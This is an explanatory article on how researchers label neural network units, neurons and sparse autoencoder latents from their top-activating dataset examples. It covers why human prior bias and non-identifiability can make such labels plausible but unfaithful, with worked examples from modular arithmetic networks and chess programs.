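# Human prior bias and interpretability illusions in explaining neural network units by their dataset examples

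## What it means to explain a unit by its examples

To find out what one part of a neural network does, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and take whatever those inputs have in common as the part's function. This is a method in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The method can go wrong in two ways. Human prior bias is the tendency to explain a part with a concept the interpreter already has, whether or not the network uses that concept. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks right on the evidence shown but does not describe what the part computes.

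### Neurons, directions and latents

A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. A unit is any part of the network that responds to an input with one number, called its activation. The simplest unit is a neuron, which is one entry in the list of values that a layer computes.

A unit can also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the neurons take the values x₁, …, xₙ on some input and the direction has the weights v₁, …, vₙ, the direction's activation is the dot product v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) represented neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as 768-dimensional vectors of this form. This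 let them apply the same procedure to neurons and randomly drawn directions.

Since about 2023 much of the work has turned to the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of few active units out of many. An encoder turns the layer's n values into a much longer list of m values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original values from that list:

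x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each fᵢ is the activation of one SAE latent (many papers say "feature"), dᵢ is the direction the decoder assigns to that latent, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that the rebuilt values are close to the originals. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs in which fewer than 60 latents were active at once, although some of these SAEs had 131,000 or more.

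The usual reason for studying a network one unit at a time, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), is that neurons are the network's smallest elements of representation, so it is natural to ask how far single neurons code for distinct properties. Neuroscientists once asked the same about the brain, and imagined a "gnostic cell" that fires only for one very specific concept, such as one's grandmother. A more practical reason is that researchers need descriptions of units to explain the network as a whole. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, proposed that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. But they can learn little from a strong connection between two neurons until they have described both, and an error in either description carries over into any explanation that relies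 on it.

### Reading the examples

To explain a unit by its examples, a researcher runs every sentence in a corpus through the network and records the unit's activation on each. A program then sorts the sentences by activation and keeps the highest, usually ten or twenty. These are the unit's top examples, generally called dataset examples when they are real inputs from a corpus. A person reads them and writes down what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues used sentences from several sources, including 164,246 questions from Quora.

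Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a pattern fairly loosely, as a property that a set of sentences shares. The property could be structural, such as all the sentences having the same length, or lexical, such as all of them containing some variant of one phrase. They counted a pattern if at least three sentences out of ten shared it. Someone who reads ten Quora questions has also seen only about one in every 16,000 of the questions that went through the network.

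Paulo and colleagues show how examples lead to a label, using a latent whose activating texts include phrases such as "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The resulting label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. This is a reasonable summary of those phrases, but not the only one. A reader could have chosen the narrower "going back" or the wider "verbs of motion".

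Whether a latent has any examples to read depends on the corpus. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from one text collection through Google's Gemma 2 9B model, about 15% of the latents in its 131,000-latent SAE never became active. With a collection closer to the SAE's training data, the figure fell to 1%.

Researchers can also match a unit with a concept by generating an artificial input that activates the unit as strongly as possible, rather than searching a corpus. This is called feature synthesis or activation maximisation. Another method, Network Dissection, uses images in which people have already marked the visual concepts and measures how well a neuron's activations align with each one. The only possible answers are the concepts that the annotators marked, so the human prior is at least explicit. When someone interprets top examples without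 such a list, the prior enters through whatever words occur to them.

### Explanations and scores from language models

Reading examples by hand is impractical for networks with hundreds of thousands of units. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to explain all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. For each neuron, GPT-4 received texts together with the neuron's activations on them and wrote a short explanation. The person or model that writes the explanation is called the explainer. OpenAI acknowledged in the accompanying announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. A little over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or better. In later tests by Paulo and colleagues, explanations from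 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as human ones.

In their pipeline, which is typical, the explainer receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each latent. Delimiters mark the activating tokens, and the strength of each activation is listed after the excerpt. The explainer's task is to describe concisely what the examples share, and it may ignore uninformative ones. Allowing this is sensible when the data are noisy, but it also makes it easier to leave out an example that does not fit.

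Researchers check automated explanations with the auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model, given only the explanation, predicts where the unit is active. They use three main tasks to measure this.

- **Simulation.** The scoring model reads a text and predicts the unit's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, i.e. 1 for predictions that rise and fall in exact proportion to the truth and 0 for predictions with no linear relation to it.
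- **Detection.** The scoring model receives whole texts, some of which activate the unit and some of which do not, and says which ones do. It need not find the token responsible.
- **Fuzzing.** The scoring model receives texts in which certain tokens carry marks, and says in which texts the marks fall on tokens that activate the unit.

The tasks test somewhat different things. Suppose a latent is active on the word "return" only in texts about finance, and the explanation is only "the word return". The scorer will do well at fuzzing, where it must recognise the right token, and worse at detection, where texts about returning home will mislead it. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. All three tasks measure how well an explanation fits a sample of activations, so the choice of sample matters as much as the choice of task. A high score on the strongest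 examples doesn't show whether the explanation fits the weaker ones.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if someone who looks at the examples thinks it fits them, so plausibility depends on the reader as well as the examples. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the unit, and this depends on the network.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), by Jing Huang and colleagues, defines a faithful explanation of a neuron in two ways. On the observational reading, a neuron represents a concept if it activates on all and only the inputs that refer to that concept. "All" and "only" can fail separately. An explanation's recall is the share of the inputs activating the neuron that fit the explanation, and its precision is the share of the inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. On the interventional reading, a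 neuron represents a concept if it carries the concept's influence on what the network does next. Testing this requires changing the neuron's value. The team applied both tests to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons and found that even the explanations with the highest confidence were unfaithful.

An explanation can correctly describe what activates a unit without showing what the network uses the unit for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences. "Activates on full stops" is true in both cases, and no number of examples can show which function the neuron serves.

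### How the two errors differ

In these terms, an interpretability illusion is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Whether an explanation is an illusion depends on the label, the evidence behind it and the unit, whereas human prior bias is a tendency of the interpreter. Some concepts come to mind more readily than others, and the interpreter would reach for them even if the network computed something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes this as a strong confirmation bias towards finding human concepts. The paper cites adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that change a network's answer, as a sign that images may contain texture-based concepts that a network can use but people probably cannot recognise. For example, an interpreter who sees ten pictures of dogs writes "dogs" and does not consider a texture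 that the pictures also share.

The bias can occur without the illusion. Suppose a reader is convinced in advance that any image network must contain curve detectors. After a glance at one neuron's top images, the reader labels it "curves", and would have done so on much weaker evidence. If the neuron does detect curves, the label is faithful despite the bias. A correct label is not so unlikely here, since networks trained on human photographs and text do sometimes learn concepts that people share.

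The illusion can also occur without the bias. The top Quora questions for neuron 221 of BERT were all about the meaning of songs, but this pattern did not hold in a different corpus. Seeing the pattern did not require projecting anything onto the questions, since a program that had no concepts and only counted shared words would have found "meaning" and "song" and made the same mistake.

Reader bias and misleading examples need different remedies. A reader who knows about the bias can list rival explanations, including unfamiliar ones, or give the examples to a second reader with different habits. Neither step helps if the examples themselves mislead, because every careful reader will then agree on the same wrong label. Collecting more examples of the same sort will not correct a biased reader who sees dogs in all of them. An input exposes both errors if the unit's response to it differs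 from what the familiar concept would lead a reader to expect, but top examples include such inputs only by luck.

### Units with several meanings and units without a name

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated kinds of input, such as legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe polysemantic neurons as a hazard because interpretations of them are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. If legal text produces the strongest activations, the top ten examples will all be legal text and the label will omit the other kinds of input.

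According to OpenAI's announcement, a neuron may be hard to describe either because it represents many distinct concepts or because it represents a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. These two cases are easy to confuse when the examples are puzzling. Each meaning of a polysemantic unit may be ordinary, so a reader can sort its examples into groups, name each group, and hope to find a better set of units with one for each group. SAEs were designed to find such units, and SAE latents scored considerably higher than neurons in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Sorting does not help when a unit has one unfamiliar function, because the groups then come from the reader's vocabulary, and splitting the unit to match them would produce several false labels.

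A mixed set of examples looks much the same whether a neuron responds to several unrelated features or to one property that the reader cannot see. A reader who finds birds, car wheels and lettering among the top images will probably call the neuron polysemantic rather than posit an unseen property. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* asks how one can be sure that such a neuron has any semantics at all. This doubt is reasonable, because Räuker and colleagues describe types of neuron that researchers can remove from a network with no real loss.

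### Why researchers still read examples

Low cost is one reason to explain units by their examples. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their setup would explain a million latents for $200. Scoring the explanations costs more, at $588 per 100,000 latents for detection and $676 for fuzzing with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but simulation costs at least $3,600 on the same basis. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection and fuzzing take about a seventeenth as long to run as simulation. Few other interpretability methods give an English sentence for every unit in a model this cheaply.

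Dataset examples are also real inputs, whereas a synthetic image that maximises a neuron's activation may resemble nothing the network ever receives. Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that natural examples can help people predict a neuron's responses better than synthetic ones do. They add that every dataset-based method is limited by the diversity of its dataset.

Researchers also use this practice on newer models. Neuronpedia, a public library of units and their explanations, lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents. This gives researchers a reason to keep labelling neurons directly.

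Some labels have survived serious attempts to disprove them. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the same series as *Zoom In*, examined neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that appeared to respond to curves. The researchers drew artificial curves and measured the neurons' responses. They also classified dataset examples at different levels of activation, including weak ones, to look for a second function, and concluded that any such function would have to be rare. The neurons responded weakly to edges and angles, which the researchers regard as a natural by-product of the way the network detects curves. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the algorithm they believed the neurons implemented. The hand-made neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations approximately as the natural ones did. Curves are easy to draw at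 any size and angle, which helps with such tests. There is no comparable way to generate every case for a latent labelled "return or reversal", and most labels in the public libraries are of that kind.

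## Why a handful of examples cannot settle what a unit detects

A label such as "return or reversal" is a claim about how a latent responds to any text, but the evidence for it is a few dozen short excerpts. A general argument shows that evidence of this kind cannot establish the claim by itself:

1. A unit is a function, which assigns an activation to every input the network could receive.
2. The interpreter sees a few of the function's highest values, on inputs from one sample.
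3. Many different functions have those same values on those inputs.
4. Something other than the examples must therefore determine which function the interpreter names. That is the interpreter's prior, i.e. what the interpreter already believed about the things units are likely to detect.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. People have raised reasonable objections at each step.

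### Objections and replies

A function over every possible input has a very large domain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ texts of 32 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. An explanation may only need to hold for inputs the network actually receives. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes this restriction by requiring a faithful explanation to match the model's intermediate activations over some distribution of data. This leaves far fewer texts, but they still vastly outnumber the examples. The label "return or reversal" also doesn't specify a distribution, so readers will assume that it holds everywhere.

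Showing the interpreter more examples, including ones that activate the unit weakly or not at all, helps reveal an explanation's precision. Top examples alone cannot reveal it because they all activate the unit. A reader who sees ten sentences about songs does not see the hundred other sentences about songs that had no effect. But if two properties always occur together in the corpus, they will also occur together in a larger sample from it.

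Suppose we record only whether a unit is active on each of 1,000 sentences. If we know ten of these values, 2⁹⁹⁰ different functions fit them, but almost all of these functions are arbitrary lists. One objection to relying on this count is that training favours simple functions, so only a few candidates deserve attention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a related reason for confidence. They argue that a network that handles unseen data well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that these regularities make a short description possible.

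Even if training favours simple functions, a function that is simple for a network may not have a short name in English. "Mentions a song title" is a short description, but detecting song titles requires some knowledge of songs. Detecting a quotation mark inside another quotation takes little more than counting, but fewer readers would think of that explanation.

The last objection is that simple explanations deserve higher priors, as they do elsewhere in science. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that treats interpretability as a problem of statistical inference, accepts simplicity as a legitimate reason to choose one explanation over another, but says it does not always narrow the choice to one.

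Interpreters can accept this argument and still use priors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that they have to, because the best explanation always depends on the interpreter's concepts and on what the interpreter finds easy to understand. In their example, anyone who trains an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear, even though the latents may seem to come from the data alone. It therefore matters whether the interpreter's prior is good and whether evidence could overturn it.

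### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much of a conclusion comes from the examples and how much from the prior. The posterior probability of an explanation H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if H were true), and P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the explanations under consideration.

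Suppose that a unit's ten top examples all quote someone who mentions a song, with the title in its own quotation marks. The interpreter considers three explanations: the unit might detect song titles, nested quotation marks, or some pattern with no name in English. All three predict the ten examples equally well, so the likelihood cancels out of Bayes' rule and each explanation's posterior probability equals its prior. The interpreter then finds that the unit also responds strongly to a sentence with nested quotation marks and no song.

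| Explanation | Prior | After ten examples | Likelihood of the new response | After the new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song titles | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Nested quotation marks | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Pattern with no name | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The ten examples do not change the interpreter's beliefs at all, although reading ten sentences about songs would probably feel like strong confirmation. The one new sentence reverses the ranking. The last column gives each product of prior and likelihood (0.018, 0.072 and 0.008) divided by their sum, 0.098.

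The ten examples are uninformative only because songs and nested quotation marks always go together in this imaginary corpus. Suppose instead that half of the sentences with nested quotation marks were about something else. If the unit detected nested quotation marks and responded equally to all of them, the chance that all ten top examples were about songs would be roughly one in a thousand. Ten examples about songs would therefore be good evidence that the unit detects song titles rather than nested quotation marks. So top examples can distinguish between some explanations, but not between properties that always occur together in the corpus.

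The new sentence leaves nested quotation marks nine times as probable as the unnamed pattern, because both explanations predict the response equally well. More sentences like it would push the probability of song titles towards zero and leave the other two explanations at 0.9 and 0.1. To separate those two, the interpreter needs an input on which their predictions differ, and it is hard to write one on purpose for a pattern one cannot describe.

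### Explanations that nobody considers

An interpreter who never thinks of an explanation has in effect given it a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by this prior, so the posterior is also zero, however many examples the interpreter sees.

Suppose the unit really detects the unnamed pattern, but the interpreter has considered only song titles and nested quotation marks, with the same prior odds of ten to one. After the new sentence, the posterior probability is 0.20 for song titles and 0.80 for nested quotation marks. Further sentences of the same kind bring the probability of nested quotation marks arbitrarily close to 1, so the interpreter grows more confident in a false explanation.

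An interpreter who has considered only song titles does even worse. The posterior for song titles is 1 both before and after the new sentence, because the interpreter has no other hypothesis to give any probability to. The only warning is that the sentence should occur just one time in fifty under that hypothesis. People do sometimes react to such a surprise by thinking of a new explanation, a step that Bayes' rule does not describe. But they have to see the surprising sentence first, and a page of top examples is unlikely to contain it.

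### Non-identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different distributions of observable data, so that enough data would determine the true value. If two values produce the same distribution, the model is non-identifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of networks. It describes an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ over questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

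L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives)

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk. When someone labels a unit from its ten top examples, the questions are whether the unit responds strongly to each of the ten sentences, and the admissible explanations are short phrases. "Song titles" and "nested quotation marks" are both correct for all ten sentences, so they tie for the lowest risk and the task is not identifiable.

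The paper also gives a small example in which a preference for simplicity makes the problem worse. A system receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher switches parts off by setting them to 0 and checks whether the output still equals X. It does when only A is left on, when only B is left on, and when both are left on, so three explanations fit.

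The correct answer is "both", but choosing the smallest explanation eliminates it and leaves a tie between A and B that cannot be broken because the system is symmetric. The researcher can discover the correct answer by forcing A to 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, whereas the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. As long as some admissible explanation is exactly right, asking more questions can reduce the number of explanations that fit but never increase it.

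Even seeing a unit's response to every possible input would not always settle what it detects. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every subnetwork that might compute XOR on its own. They found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the logical operations its neurons could be carrying out, given their activations. On average, about 536 interpretations per circuit fit the activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

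A single neuron can have two readings. Suppose a neuron takes two binary inputs, and its activation is 0 when both are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. Someone who counts any activation above 0.25 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while someone who uses a threshold of 0.75 will conclude that it computes AND. The label depends on the threshold even when the interpreter has seen the neuron's response to every possible input.

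Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one here either. The number of explanations did fall when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, up to about four, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from large language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

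Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a more realist view. They hold that a trained network's own computations amount to an idealised explanation of its behaviour, and that a good human explanation matches it step by step. Non-identifiability does not refute this view, because there may be one true explanation that the available evidence is not enough to identify. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist still needs enough evidence to identify it.

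A pragmatist may accept several explanations if each helps to predict or control the model, but this is harder when someone has to act on one of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the result of Méloux and colleagues and traces the effect of seven analysis choices through to a regulatory statement. It concludes that circuit-level evidence does not hold up under defensible changes in the analysis.

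### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes non-identifiability from three other failures, and labels based on top examples are open to all four.

Estimation error is variation that comes from the sample or the procedure. A different random part of the corpus might have produced a different top ten, and a different reader might have written a different label. Larger samples and repeated readings reduce this error. The dead salmon of the title comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put the fish in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, run without the necessary statistical correction, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper's own demonstration, on a BERT model with random weights, combines this failure with a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed.

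An explanation is misspecified if even the best explanation of the allowed form fits the system poorly. This happens when the explainer has to describe a polysemantic unit in one short phrase. No choice of examples will make such a phrase accurate, but if it scores poorly on a broad sample of inputs, that can reveal the problem.

Non-identifiability is harder to notice because the explanation fits the examples well. In the imaginary corpus, taking a larger sample or asking a second reader would give no reason to doubt the explanation "song titles".

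The remaining failure is to measure one thing and make a claim about another. In the paper's example, a researcher uses a simple classifier to read a concept off a network's activations, then reports that the network computes that concept. A reader of top examples makes the same mistake when they assume that what activates a unit is also what the network uses it for. OpenAI's full-stop neuron shows that the two can differ.

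The remedies can conflict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the set of admissible explanations when too many fit the data. An interpreter who accepts only familiar concepts has already done this, and will usually end up with one explanation. But the restriction may exclude the true explanation, replacing non-identifiability with misspecification. The paper recommends reporting such restrictions so that readers can treat them as assumptions rather than findings. It also recommends reporting every explanation that fits. For the ten examples above, the label would then be "song titles or nested quotation marks", which is clumsier but accurate about the evidence.

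### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. If t is still in the future, every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. But a person who expects all emeralds to be grue would expect those first observed after t to be blue. Goodman asked why people are right to expect green ones instead.

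One can invent such a label for any unit. For example, "song titles in Quora questions, and cooking verbs everywhere else" fits ten Quora questions about songs. No one would propose this label, but nothing in the ten questions rules it out.

Whether "grue" is simpler than "green" depends on the vocabulary one starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" is complicated and mentions a time. But in a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before t and green otherwise), speakers would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise. This matters more for networks than for emeralds, since a network may have concepts that people lack.

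Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an article Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that this does not solve the riddle. Even if it did, entrenchment depends on human habits of prediction, so it supports a familiar label for a unit only to the extent that the network has learned to divide up its inputs as people do.

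Goodman had also criticised a method for finding properties that closely resembles reading top examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains that Rudolf Carnap had proposed to recover properties from similarity alone, by grouping together things that all resemble one another. One of the two problems Goodman found, which the entry illustrates with coloured bars, is that if green never appears without black, the method finds the black group but misses the green one. Goodman called this the difficulty of constant companionship, and the song titles and nested quotation marks are companions in the same sense.

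The other problem arises when one bar is green and black, another is black and red, and a third is green and red. Each pair shares a colour, so the method groups all three, although no colour appears in all of them. A reader can make the same mistake by noticing a different resemblance between each pair of examples, and will then probably choose a label vague enough to cover them all.

Goodman's observer must wait until t to compare the predictions, but a researcher can write a sentence with nested quotation marks and no song and measure the unit's response within seconds. If an interpreter has thought of two explanations that predict different responses, an experiment can usually decide between them, though doubt remains about explanations that nobody has proposed.

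### How often labels are wrong

None of these arguments shows how often explanations based on examples are wrong. They apply to every generalisation from a sample, including well-tested labels such as "curves" in InceptionV1. The count of 45,000 explanations that fit the XOR network does not show how likely a researcher would be to choose a wrong one.

The error rate depends on how common it is for properties to always occur together in the corpora researchers use, and on how well people's priors match what networks learn. Both are empirical questions. If interpreters who give "song titles" a prior of 0.90 are right about nine such units in ten, most of their labels will be correct, even when the top examples did not change their beliefs.

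## Networks found to use concepts people would not have guessed

Researchers can check how well people's priors match what networks learn by looking at the few networks they have decoded without relying on dataset examples. Several of these networks use a concept that almost nobody would have proposed from a list of inputs.

### Addition by trigonometry

In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models, on addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered almost all of the others correctly.

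The network does not work with digits or columns. It represents each number a as a set of angles. For a frequency k, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113. Counting from 0 to 113 then makes exactly k full turns, which puts 113 in the same place as 0, as this arithmetic requires. The network's first layer holds the sines and cosines of these angles for a handful of frequencies. The middle layers combine the two inputs in the way given by two identities from school trigonometry:

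cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last layer then scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

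Nanda and colleagues found this by splitting the network's weights and activations into waves. Ten directions in the middle layer, two per frequency, match the cosine or sine of w(a + b), which explains 93% to 98% of their variance. A five-term formula explains 95% of the variance in the outputs, and replacing the real outputs with it reduced the network's test error. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. These removal experiments are the strongest evidence because they show that the network depends on the waves rather than merely containing them.

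### A unit that seems to detect multiples of 8

Suppose a unit's activation on the number a is cos(2π·14a/113), a wave with one of the five frequencies. An interpreter who sees the unit's activations on the numbers 0 to 49 will find that the seven highest are on 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48. These are all the multiples of 8 in that range, so the interpreter labels the unit "multiples of 8".

But the wave peaks every 113/14 (about 8.07) numbers, so each multiple of 8 falls slightly further short of its peak than the one before. By 104 the gap is almost 1, and 105 is much closer to the peak.

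| Input | Distance from nearest peak | Activation | Multiple of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.000 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.998 | Yes |
| 105 | 0.07 | 0.998 | No |
| 97 | 0.14 | 0.994 | No |
| 89 | 0.21 | 0.986 | No |
| 48 | 0.43 | 0.945 | Yes |
| 49 | 0.57 | 0.903 | No |
| 104 | 0.93 | 0.750 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.00 | −1.000 | No |

If we count the unit as active above 0.9, the label fits the numbers 0 to 49 very well. All seven multiples of 8 activate the unit (100% precision), and they make up seven of the eight active numbers (88% recall). Over the full range, only nine of the fifteen multiples of 8 activate the unit (60% precision), and they make up nine of the seventeen active numbers (53% recall).

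Some natural checks would have made the interpreter more confident in the wrong label. For example, the next two multiples of 8 after 48, which are 56 and 64, have activations of 0.925 and 0.903. Testing 57 would have helped, because it has exactly the same activation as 56. A list of the ten strongest inputs from 0 to 49 would also have ended with 49, 41 and 33, which might have made a careful reader hesitate, but an explainer allowed to ignore uninformative examples could easily drop those three.

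With the full range available, the strongest inputs are 0, 8, 105, 16, 97, 24 and 89. An interpreter might now call the unit polysemantic and say that it detects both multiples of 8 and numbers one above a multiple of 8. That describes the strong activations quite accurately, but it splits one function into two. It also relies on divisibility by 8, which has no use in the network's arithmetic because every number is a multiple of 8 modulo 113. For example, 1 is a multiple of 8 because 8 × 99 = 792, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113.

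McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give a better description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They prove that a first-layer neuron that follows such waves is active only on an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that can be reached from a central number in a few equal steps around the circle. For frequency 14 the step is 105, which on a circle of 113 numbers is the same as going back by 8. So the unit detects numbers that can be reached from zero in a few steps of size 8, in either direction. An interpreter who has never thought of arranging the numbers in a circle gives this explanation a prior of zero.

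### Multiplication and the wrong order of numbers

Earlier studies looked for waves in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime and found every frequency at once, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that they got this result because they had put the numbers in the wrong order.

Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply two of them by adding their exponents, as with ordinary logarithms. Nguyen trained the same kind of network as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication and tested whether each of its 512 neurons follows a single wave. None did with the numbers in their usual order, but 496 did when the numbers were ordered by exponent, and four frequencies stood out where none had before.

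We can construct a unit for this network too, one that follows the wave of frequency 2, which is one of the network's four frequencies. Its ten strongest inputs are 1, 3, 9, 25, 38, 75, 88, 104, 110 and 112. A careful reader might notice that these form pairs that add up to 113, but would be unlikely to think of exponents of 3. This unit does the same job as the one in the addition network. But readers would probably give it no label at all or dismiss it as noise, whereas they would confidently give the addition unit a wrong label.

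Nguyen's workshop paper has a single author. The mechanism appeared in about 80% of the training runs with different random starting points, so some networks may multiply in another way. The paper still shows that whether researchers find a pattern depends on which patterns they are able to look for.

### Arithmetic in large language models

Large models also represent numbers as waves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a straight axis. They propose that the models add by turning the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, much as the small network does with its angles. They tested this by intervening on the activations. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the neurons of a small model trained on compositional arithmetic almost perfectly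 fit a sum of two cosines, one for each number.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in any sum, and then converting 14 to February. People might expect the model to add modulo 12 directly, because language models represent the months on a circle. It does use waves for the addition, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12.

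The main evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered 14 or, oddly, 114. Copying from month questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. When the model had named the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the copied activations still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The same 28 neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

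An interpreter can be biased towards an exotic concept as well as a familiar one, especially after a famous paper has made the exotic one easy to think of. Here, a researcher who had learned from the small networks to expect modular arithmetic would have looked at the circle of months and guessed wrong. A person who does such sums by counting past twelve and then subtracting twelve would have made a closer guess.

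### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any person. Earlier researchers had looked inside chess programs for human ideas such as king safety, and had found activations that correlate with them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes a study in which Schut and colleagues (2023) looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They developed one procedure for finding such concepts and another for teaching them to grandmasters.

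Four grandmasters took part, each of whom had won a classical, blitz or women's world championship. Hewitt and colleagues report that the teaching succeeded and conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable.

The teaching provides evidence that a label cannot, because a person who can apply a concept to new positions after instruction has learned something more general than the examples. However, the grandmaster and the program could still disagree about positions that nobody tested. The study also focused on teachable concepts, so it could not have found one beyond the best human players. Its learners were about as close to AlphaZero's level as people get, and an average club player might have learned nothing from the same lessons.

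In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo chose the move because of some general pattern on the board, but say that nobody yet understands that pattern.

### Units that respond to what is missing

It can be hard to guess what a unit responds to even when every concept involved is familiar. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in image networks that respond to the absence of a concept. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation.

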